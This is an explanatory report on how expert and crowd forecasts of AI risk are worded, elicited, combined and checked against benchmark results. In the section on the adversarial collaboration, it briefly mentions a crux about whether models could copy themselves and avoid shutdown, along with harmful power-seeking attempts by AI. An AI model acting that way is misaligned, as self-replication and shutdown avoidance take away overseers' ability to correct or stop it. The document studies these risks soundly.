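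Research on how people read risks gives some guidance, though understanding a number is easier than producing one. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that counts of people, such as 3 in 10,000, may work better than percentages for risks below 1%. Risks should share the same denominator, because people who compare 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may take the second for the larger risk. But the evidence is mixed, and *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes an experiment in which people understood weather forecasts better as probabilities than as frequencies.

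Experts have trouble giving probabilities in several formats. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes work with Dutch doctors on cancer of the oesophagus. The disease is uncommon in the Netherlands, and the doctors found it very hard to picture a hundred patients with the same set of characteristics. Choosing between lotteries, another standard way to elicit a probability, took too long and involved situations that were too rare or unethical to imagine. When the doctors marked several probabilities on a single line, they tended to space the marks to look tidy.

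A commenter on the institute's plan to *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggested asking forecasters whether one event is more or less likely than another. This spares them from inventing a number with many zeros. But the choice of comparison could change the answer, as the lightning example may have done. Until someone has tested experts with several formats, a forecast of a very small probability should come with the exact question format and examples used to elicit it.

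### When the criteria miss the event

A well-worded question can still fail if the event happens in a form the question's writers didn't expect. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included a question on when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030.

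On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive did not settle the question, even though most people would say it restricted an AI model. The criteria covered only restrictions on a release, and Anthropic had already released both models.

The distinction matters because some panelists who expected a late date had argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product and rarely stop its release. A directive against models already on the market is consistent with that view, but under a looser criterion it would have counted as evidence against those panelists. Still, a reader who sees only "50% by 2030" will probably take it as the chance of any serious government intervention, which is higher.

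A writer could add a second question about models already in use, or widen the first to cover both. The wider question would be closer to what most readers care about, but its criteria would need to exclude minor measures, such as a routine export rule that affects a few customers.

### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose an official asks experts, "Will AI be dangerous in biology by 2028?" They could take this to be about AI's exam scores, its uplift (how much it helps people cause harm) or an actual outbreak, so their answers could differ widely even if they agreed on what to expect for all three.

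The official could begin by asking about uplift: "By 2028, will language models help untrained people do the laboratory work needed to make a dangerous virus?" This question doesn't cover help to trained scientists, who may be more likely to make such a virus, or whether anybody would try to make one.

Researchers can't responsibly have novices make a dangerous virus, so the next version of the question uses a safe substitute: "Will language models help untrained people complete a fixed set of laboratory tasks with harmless viruses?" The official now learns nothing about steps that only dangerous viruses require or about getting materials past a supplier's checks.

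A question about whether models "help" has to specify a comparison and an effect size. The official could ask whether the completion rate will be at least 20 percentage points higher for people with models than for people with only the internet, but then a difference of 19 points would count the same as none. Asking for quantiles of the difference avoids the cut-off, but it doesn't give the official a single probability to quote, and some respondents may enter the quantiles in the wrong order. A difference in points also doesn't show the starting level, and a rise from 0% to 5% might matter more than one from 60% to 65%.

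"By 2028" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, so the official chooses 31 December 2027 as the last day for publishing results. Because trials take months to run and write up, the models tested will date from early 2027 or before. The trial will use models that are on public sale when it starts, which excludes stronger models that companies keep to themselves. It will still count if a government later withdraws the models it used.

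Finally, there may be no trial. If that counted as "no difference", forecasters would have to mix their views about AI with their views about research funding. The official can instead cancel the question in that case, at the price of learning nothing if nobody runs a trial. Forecasters should then answer for the worlds in which somebody thought a trial worth paying for, and in those worlds models may look more dangerous than usual. The result is long:

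> Consider the first randomised trial, with results published by 31 December 2027, in which at least 100 people without laboratory training attempt the attached list of tasks with harmless viruses. One group may use any language model on public sale when the trial starts, and the other may use only the internet without language models. By how many percentage points will the first group's completion rate exceed the second's? Give your 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. If nobody publishes such a trial by that date, we will cancel the question.

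Two experts who answer this question are at least forecasting the same thing, but the official still needs other questions about trained scientists, unreleased models and people's willingness to attack. In the exchange about scenarios, LEAP similarly argued that no single question could meet every reasonable demand and that readers should treat the survey as a portfolio of questions.

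## How are the judgements of several experts combined?

A government that wants one number from several experts has to choose how to combine their answers, even if they all answer the same question in the same form. Suppose it asks five experts for the chance of some AI-assisted disaster before 2030, and they answer 0.05%, 0.3%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The mean is about 5.3%, the median is 1%, and the geometric mean of the odds, another common choice, is about 1.1%.

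To get the last figure, turn each probability $p$ into odds, $p/(1-p)$, so that 20% becomes 0.25, or one to four. Multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and turn the result back into a probability:

$$o = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{5} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/5} \approx 0.0115, \qquad \frac{o}{1+o} \approx 1.1\%$$

### Which average?

The mean makes sense if the experts have five rival theories and each theory has a one in five chance of being correct. The chance of disaster is then a fifth of 20%, plus a fifth of 5%, and so on. The mean $\bar p$ also comes with a guarantee. Whatever the outcome $y$,

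$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2.$$

The left side is the Brier score of the mean, and the first term on the right is the average of the experts' own scores. The mean therefore never scores worse than the experts on average, and its advantage grows with their disagreement. It can still score worse than the best expert. However, one expert can dominate the mean. Of the mean's 5.3 percentage points, 4 come from the expert who said 20%, and if that expert had said 40%, the mean would be 9.3%.

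The median is a good defence against mistakes, such as an expert typing 20 instead of 0.2. But it can be 1% whether the two highest answers are 2% and 3% or 60% and 90%, and a government preparing for a disaster would surely want to know which.

The geometric mean of odds suits experts whose answers differ by orders of magnitude and who are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It also gives the same result whether the analyst updates the pooled figure on new evidence or asks the experts again. If a laboratory result doubles every expert's odds, the geometric mean doubles either way. The ordinary mean becomes 10.0% if the analyst updates the pooled 5.3%, but 9.1% if the experts update separately.

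The geometric mean is very sensitive to low estimates. If the lowest estimate had been 0.0005% instead of 0.05%, the geometric mean would fall from 1.1% to under 0.5%, while the ordinary mean would hardly move. A single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero. This is a serious problem for forecasts of rare harms, because a change of format can shift very small probabilities enormously.

### Pushing the pooled forecast towards 0 or 1

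Any of these averages can be too cautious. Suppose two experts start at even odds for an event, and each finds a different clue that raises their probability to 70%. Every average gives 70%, but somebody who knew both clues would multiply the odds, $7/3 \times 7/3 \approx 5.4$, and say 84%.

Forecasters correct for this by "extremizing", which means raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. The right power in the example is 2, but it would be 1 if both experts had found the same clue, because 70% would already include everything they knew. The blog post *Is The Wisdom of Crowds Prone to Exaggeration?* found signs that the combined forecasts on Metaculus were too cautious. Events with forecasts near 0% happened less often than the crowd expected, and events with forecasts near 100% happened more often.

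For rare harms, this correction can move the estimate in the wrong direction. A power of 1.5 would cut the five experts' 1.1% to about 0.12%, but the formula assumes that they all started from even odds. If such disasters normally have a chance of one in 10,000, experts who say 1% have all found reasons to raise their estimates. If those reasons differ, the combined figure should be higher than 1%. Analysts also need many settled questions to estimate the right power, and they have no set of past AI disasters to use.

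### Weighting experts by test questions

The averages above weight all experts equally. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, describes the classical model, which weights experts by their answers to test questions. Each expert answers about ten questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows but the expert does not. For a panel on language models, the questions might be about the scores of little-known models on various benchmarks. In a common version, the expert answers each question with 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.

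If an expert's quantiles are right, 5% of the true values will fall below the lowest number, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above. Call these expected shares $p_i$ and the observed shares $s_i$. With $N$ questions, the mismatch is

$$r = 2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}.$$

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. The analyst approximates it using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score ranges from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

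Suppose Priya answers ten questions by giving a range for each. One true value falls below her range, four fall in the lower half, five in the upper half and none above. Her calibration score is 0.68. Karl's ranges are too narrow, so three true values fall below them, two in the lower half, two in the upper half and three above. His score is 0.0018.

The information score measures how narrow an expert's ranges are compared with a flat distribution over all the values the panel considered, plus a small margin. Halving the width of a range roughly doubles the score. An expert can earn a high information score just by giving narrow ranges, so the model multiplies that score by the calibration score to get the expert's weight. Information scores in a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three and calibration scores by several orders of magnitude, so calibration nearly always decides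 which experts get the most weight. Even with three times Priya's information score, Karl would get less than 1% of the weight.

The model can also drop experts whose calibration is below a cut-off. If the analyst picks the cut-off that gives the pooled forecast the best score, usually only one or two experts keep any weight. The analyst still publishes the other experts' reasons, but a government that assembled twelve specialists may be unhappy to rely on the numbers of only one or two.

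### Does weighting work on new questions?

Experts' forecasts do show overconfidence that could be corrected. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) analysed 6,761 forecasts that 526 experts made on 580 test questions across 49 studies. The true values fell at the very bottom and top of the experts' ranges much more often than they should have.

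Cooke added nine newer studies and compared performance weights with equal weights across 58 studies. Performance weights had the better calibration score in 45 of them and the better combined score in 53. In a study of political violence with 16 experts, however, equal weights had the better calibration score, at 0.44 compared with 0.13 for performance weights.

This comparison favours weighting, because the same questions are used to set the weights and to judge the result. The decision analyst Robert Clemen made this objection in 2008. A fairer test uses some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to judge them, but ten questions don't leave many for each, and the result can depend on how the analyst divides them. Cooke reports that performance weights also do better in these tests, by a margin that would occur by chance about twice in ten million tries.

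Cooke also randomly shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times. If the experts differed only by luck, the shuffled panels would look like the real ones, and on the whole they did not. Cooke estimates that luck alone could still explain the differences in a fifth to a quarter of the studies. This is good evidence that some experts are better than their colleagues at test questions. It is much less certain that ten questions are enough to identify them, or that experts who are good at guessing benchmark scores are also good at estimating the chance of an outbreak.

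Weighting also can't remove an error that all the experts share. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 test questions. Nane and Cooke found that the question explained 55% of the variation in where the true value fell within an expert's range, while the expert explained less than 2%. On one question, the true value was at or above the 95% quantile of 18 of the 20 experts.

Part of the dispute is about what makes a good forecaster. Nane and Cooke imagine two people who forecast rain for 1,000 days, each using 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95% for 100 days apiece. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days with a forecast below 50% and on 99% of the days with a forecast above 50%. On the scale used earlier, the first has a Brier score of 0.17 and the second has a better score of 0.09. Nane and Cooke treat this as a fault in the Brier score,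 because the second forecaster's probabilities are clearly wrong. But anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would prefer the second forecaster. If a panel has one well-calibrated but vague member and one badly calibrated member who can tell dangerous models from safe ones, the classical model might select the wrong person.

### Platforms and prediction markets

A prediction market also gives some people more influence than others, but without testing them. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If the price is 70 cents, someone who thinks the event has an 80% chance expects to make 10 cents on each contract, and their buying pushes the price up. People therefore read a price of 70 cents as a probability of about 70%. Confident traders can bet more, and traders who are often wrong run out of money. A Yale study found that 3% of traders on Polymarket, a large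 exchange, were responsible for its accuracy, according to Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026).

Metaculus users state probabilities instead of trading contracts, and the site combines their forecasts with a formula. In a tournament with almost 300 geopolitical questions, such polls had 10–20% less error than markets, as one of the researchers wrote in Scientific American. A record on about 20 questions was enough to identify skilled forecasters and give them more weight.

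In a much larger check, Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues at Tel Aviv University compared 1,014,122 forecasts with their outcomes. They published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026 (an earlier version was titled *The knowability of the future*). The forecasts came from Metaculus and three markets (Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold) and covered ten years and twelve subjects. Overall, they were well calibrated.

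*Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reports that forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. Later forecasts were more accurate mainly because they better distinguished events that happened from events that didn't. But forecasts were systematically too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for those involving elections.

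Lowering every platform forecast about AI for this reason would be rash. "Technology" covers much more than language models, and the average error across a whole subject is weak evidence about one question on next year's benchmark scores.

Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, argued that calibrated forecasts can still be useless, like Anna's 30% for every question. He was disagreeing with Tabarrok (2026), who wrote of the calibration result in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, "Can't beat that." Decker compared the markets' Brier scores with those of other public forecasts and found that the markets consistently did better against everything except sports betting, which is itself a market. He separately tested whether more money makes prices more accurate, and found that extra cash from traders' lucky wins elsewhere did not do so in the short run.

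Prediction markets can beat professional forecasters. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) used five years of Kalshi prices on daily high temperatures in seven American cities. After an hour of trading, the market's error was about 10% lower than that of the best public forecast.

Those markets settle every day, while a market on a rare AI disaster before 2030 would take years. Suppose a "yes" contract costs 2 cents and a trader thinks the true chance is 0.1%. The trader can buy "no" for 98 cents and make 2 cents in about three years, which is less than a savings account would normally pay. Few people therefore have a reason to correct a price that is slightly too high. If the disaster is bad enough, people who bought "yes" may also not survive to collect.

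Prices for rare events can also change sharply with the news. After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship in May 2026, a Polymarket price implied a 19% chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year. By the time Scientific American published *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, the implied chance had fallen to 5%.

### Delphi and IDEA

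Unlike these methods, the Delphi method requires experts to explain their estimates to each other, but without meeting. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it in the 1950s for military forecasting. Each expert sends an estimate and reasons to a coordinator, who returns an anonymous summary of everyone's estimates and reasons. The experts then keep or revise their estimates, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to contradict a famous colleague or to change their minds without embarrassment. Panels can also be large, and one Delphi study on AI had 272 experts.

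The exchange is most useful when people have read the question differently. If the expert who said 20% was counting failed attacks and the other four weren't, their written reasons should show this by the second round. But people may move towards the median just because it is the median. If all five experts moved to 1% for that reason, their agreement would look reassuring even though none of them had learned anything.

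The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which came out of Australian work on biosecurity and conservation, keeps the private estimates but adds open discussion. Each expert first studies the question alone and gives an estimate. The experts then see all the answers, usually under code names, and a facilitator leads a discussion of the evidence and of what the question means. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these without requiring the experts to agree.

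For a quantity, the protocol asks four things in this order:

1. What is the lowest value you think is realistic?
2. What is the highest?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies in your range?

The extremes come first so that people don't settle on one figure and then add a little on either side. Since experts choose their own confidence, the facilitator has to stretch or shrink the ranges to a common level. For a level of 80%, a best guess $B$, a low value $L$, a high value $H$ and a confidence of $C$ percent, the usual rule is

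$$L' = B - (B-L)\frac{80}{C}, \qquad H' = B + (H-B)\frac{80}{C}.$$

An expert might estimate with 60% confidence that access to a model will raise novices' completion rate in a laboratory trial by 4 to 20 percentage points, with a best guess of 10. The adjusted range is 2 to 23.3 points. The rule is used for convenience and can produce impossible values, such as a completion rate above 100%, which the facilitator then has to cut off at the nearest possible value.

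The facilitator usually averages the low values, the best guesses and the high values separately. When experts disagree, this can produce a range where none of them expected the answer to be. For example, ranges of 0 to 10 points and 20 to 30 points average to 10 to 20. Cooke's model avoids this by mixing the experts' whole distributions, which here would leave most of the probability in the two original ranges. Researchers have used IDEA to supply numbers for a model of cyber risk, where a misleadingly narrow range would distort the final estimate.

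Discussion also reduces how much an analyst should extremize. Once experts have shared their evidence, each estimate already includes the others' evidence, so pushing the average closer to 0% or 100% would count that evidence twice.

### Does discussion bring experts together on AI risk?

In April and May 2023, after the XPT revealed large disagreements about AI, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people from both sides to work out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on 11 "concerned" and 11 "sceptical" participants. The concerned participants were all domain experts, referred by the Effective Altruism community and by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. Over eight weeks, participants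 read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Many participants said the changes in their forecasts had not come from arguments made during the project.

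Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main problem. However, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right. The groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely. The median forecast in each group was about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

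The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. To measure a crux, the Forecasting Research Institute used conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. The project's data repository, *adversarial collab*, gives the example of Eve, who puts the chance of AI doom at 3%. She gives a 15% chance to a cyberattack killing or injuring at least 100 people before 2030, but an attack wouldn't change her 3%, so the question has no value for her. If an attack would instead raise her estimate to 10%, then no attack would have to lower it to about 1.8%, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 3%.

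One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that models had dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said a real demonstration would shift their views where theory had not. The concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair, the expected effect of learning the answer was to close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress mattered even less. Apart from the METR question, the groups mostly had different cruxes. The concerned group's highest-ranked ones were about research on making AI safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power.

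The two groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, such as a large fall in population or human wellbeing, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping events by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived, and put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps.

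Discussing the results, one reader suggested that the concerned group might rely on long arguments only because it was predicting a break with historical precedent. Another thought this was probably right, but replied that there is strong reason to doubt a long argument if it fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. Both points seem fair, but superforecasters earned their records on questions that were resolved within months or a few years, and it is unclear how well those records indicate accuracy on questions about 2100.

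Such a small change of mind is not unusual, even when adversaries can run experiments together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked on joint projects with their opponents. About 34% said somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. The participants in the AI project had no experiment to run, and most of their questions will not be resolved until 2030.

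Pooling would hide this disagreement. The mean of the two final medians, 20% and 0.12%, is about 10%, and the geometric mean of their odds is 1.7%. The median of all 22 forecasts would depend mainly on how many people the institute had recruited from each side. A government would learn more from seeing the two medians separately, with the reasons for each.

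## How well have experts predicted what language models can do?

Forecasts of test scores have the longest track record, because the scores needed to check them usually appear soon after a model's release. Since 2021, most groups have underestimated progress, but some forecasts for 2025 were almost exactly right and a few were too high.

### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks tested language models. MATH contains problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested whether a program could recognise actions in short videos and objects in pictures subtly altered to fool it. The forecasters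 came from Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate forecasts, and each question had a prize pool of $5,000.

The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt thought the second figure was surprisingly high. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), the best MATH score had already reached 50.3% by June 2022. On MMLU the forecasters expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far in the upper tails of the forecast distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than expected on videos and somewhat slower on the altered pictures.

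Bad luck made the MATH miss look worse, because the 50.3% result came out on the last day that counted. Hypermind's form also limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, one of them, thought a wider range might have covered the MMLU result but very probably not the MATH one. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. The group gave only about a 25% chance that the best MATH score would be above 50.3% in 2026, four years later.

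The forecasts for the second year were better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published personal forecasts for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared them with the results. The MATH score of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU score was at the 66th, so neither was a surprise. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were slightly more accurate. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH about right but were again far too low on MMLU. One commenter suspected that some of their forecasts had not been updated since the year before.

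Steinhardt had also written down the reasoning behind the forecast, so it was possible to check whether the forecast was right for the right reasons. Most of the expected improvements had happened, but Steinhardt had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. The result also depended on the question's rule against calculators. Soon after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code reached 84.3% on MATH, which would not have counted under that rule.

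Open Philanthropy analysed a Metaculus tournament on AI and found that forecasters had also underestimated progress on benchmarks there, even though the tournament offered cash prizes for accuracy.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022, so its participants could learn from the MATH surprise before they finished. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and half were experts in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered up to 172 questions over four stages of discussion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament rewarded participants partly for accuracy and partly for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

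By mid-2025, 38 questions had known outcomes. Four were about AI scores or achievements, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts. The last row is about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students, where AI systems first reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

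| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these figures are the probabilities that models would do at least this well, a calibrated forecaster's should average about 50% over many questions. The experts' average of 24.6% is low, but that may be due to chance, since there are only four results and the same few companies produced them all. The superforecasters' average of 9.7% is harder to attribute to chance.

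The superforecasters' early answers suggest that some of them weren't following the field. In the first stage, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Steinhardt thinks this was because they had missed Minerva, the Google model that had just reached 50.3%. Their forecasts rose after discussion but stayed below the experts'. The experts' median for 2024 was 80%, close to Steinhardt's own forecast of 80.7%.

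Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy, weapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant was less accurate than two very simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which perhaps made it more accurate than the no-change formula but not the trend formula.

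The tournament's organisers also hoped to learn whether people who forecast well over a few years hold particular views about the long run. They sorted participants into quarters by accuracy and compared the quarters' estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero. The forecasting record therefore doesn't support either the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk or the experts' higher ones, even though the experts did better on AI benchmarks. The next group of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have said that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

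### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, asked its readers and followers to forecast the year in AI. The 421 people who answered were not representative of experts. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, but usually no more than five years. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

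Epoch AI compared the survey's median forecasts for five benchmarks with the best results at the end of the year. Where the "start" column has two figures, the second is the new record that OpenAI's o3 model set while the survey was open.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning research problems | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
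| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 55.0%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2.0%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

(RE-Bench has its own scale, on which 0 is the performance of the code that the model starts from and 1 is that of human experts.)

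The FrontierMath and RE-Bench forecasts were nearly perfect, though the RE-Bench result comes from a model that testers had run on only five of the seven problems. A stronger model might have scored higher. The largest miss was on Cybench. Some respondents had expected companies not to publicize high scores, because a model that wins hacking competitions might attract attention from regulators. Others wrote that the tasks were hard but did not check how fast scores had been rising.

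The forecasters greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected the combined annualised revenue (the current rate of income, stated per year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern about technology. The median forecaster expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

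The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels that it assigned to its models under its safety framework. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, 30% that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, and 65% that the level for autonomous action would rise from low to medium. All three rises happened. The Brier score for these answers is

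$$\frac{(0.60-1)^2 + (0.30-1)^2 + (0.65-1)^2}{3} = \frac{0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225}{3} \approx 0.26.$$

Someone who knew nothing and said 50% each time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are far too few to judge the respondents by, even though their score looks bad in comparison. If their probabilities had been exactly right, their expected score would have been 0.23, and all three rises would still have happened together about 12% of the time, assuming the rises were independent. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April.

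The low figure for weapons seems to come partly from how respondents read the threshold. A model could reach "high" either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to somebody with basic training. Many respondents explained why the first was unlikely but underestimated the second.

Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but they were no more accurate. If anything, those who gave later dates did slightly better. So this survey is no more useful than the XPT for identifying whose long-run views are right.

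### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest repeated the exercise with the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists questions about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and uplift. The survey closed on 25 January 2026, and most of its questions can't be scored until the year ends. The group's staff had done well the year before, with two finishing 10th and 16th out of 413, although they too had overestimated some benchmarks.

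One of the 2026 questions is about METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can handle. METR records or estimates how long each of its software tasks takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% time horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is much shorter.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey and later joined METR, published a forecast of the best model's 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by year-end. Recent progress had perhaps been faster, so Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with an 80% chance of staying below 40. By February, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*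 (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours in December.

That February estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once. Cotra doubted that METR could make enough harder tasks to measure the best models by December. The forecast was probably too low, but it may be hard to say by how much.

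Cotra also forecast ten specific achievements, giving five an 80% chance of happening during 2026 and the other five a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored the forecasts in August. AI had clearly managed two of the likelier five. It had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and solved the hardest problem at the Mathematical Olympiad, where several systems got perfect scores. It had probably also made a passable two-hour visual novel (a simple story game), which was a third. Of the five unlikely achievements, one had happened at least in spirit, but no AI had organised a wedding for 100 guests. AI agents had proved results good enough for a top mathematics journal, though they might not have written them up well enough to be published.

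Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected. But if the forecasts were calibrated, about four of the first five milestones and one of the second five should happen by the end of December. By mid-August, three of the first five and one of the second five had happened, which is quite close to that. Mathematics was clearly ahead of the forecast, while video and party planning were about on schedule.

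### LEAP's forecasts of coding and mathematics

LEAP's experts have been further off. In the summer of 2025, their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2030 was 75%. A quarter of them expected 60% or less, and 23% gave a median forecast of 90% or more, according to Murphy and colleagues. Only 6% of the public expected a score that high, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The best score passed 90% in 2026. By September it had reached 94%, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a LEAP panelist, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

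The official figure could differ slightly, because the September score presumably comes from Epoch AI's corrected set of problems. LEAP's rule calls for the April 2025 version, on which even a perfect model would lose marks on any problem whose recorded answer was wrong. A great many recorded answers would have to be wrong to bring 94% down to what the median expert expected for 2030.

A small play-money market on Manifold had been much closer. In July 2025, *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* implied a 57% chance that a model would reach 80% by the end of 2026. The information needed for a better forecast was therefore public at the time, though one small market's success could also be luck.

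In December 2025 the panel made a similar mistake about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% around the time the survey closed. Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025.

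These numbers exaggerate the improvement. A reader pointed out that the subset had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. The best individual score therefore rose from 7% to 33%, but the number of problems that at least one model could solve rose only from three to at least five. Still, the experts had predicted that a result this large was five years away.

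LEAP's panel appears to have underestimated how quickly METR's time horizon would grow. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The survey gave the current record as 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's median and close to the other two.

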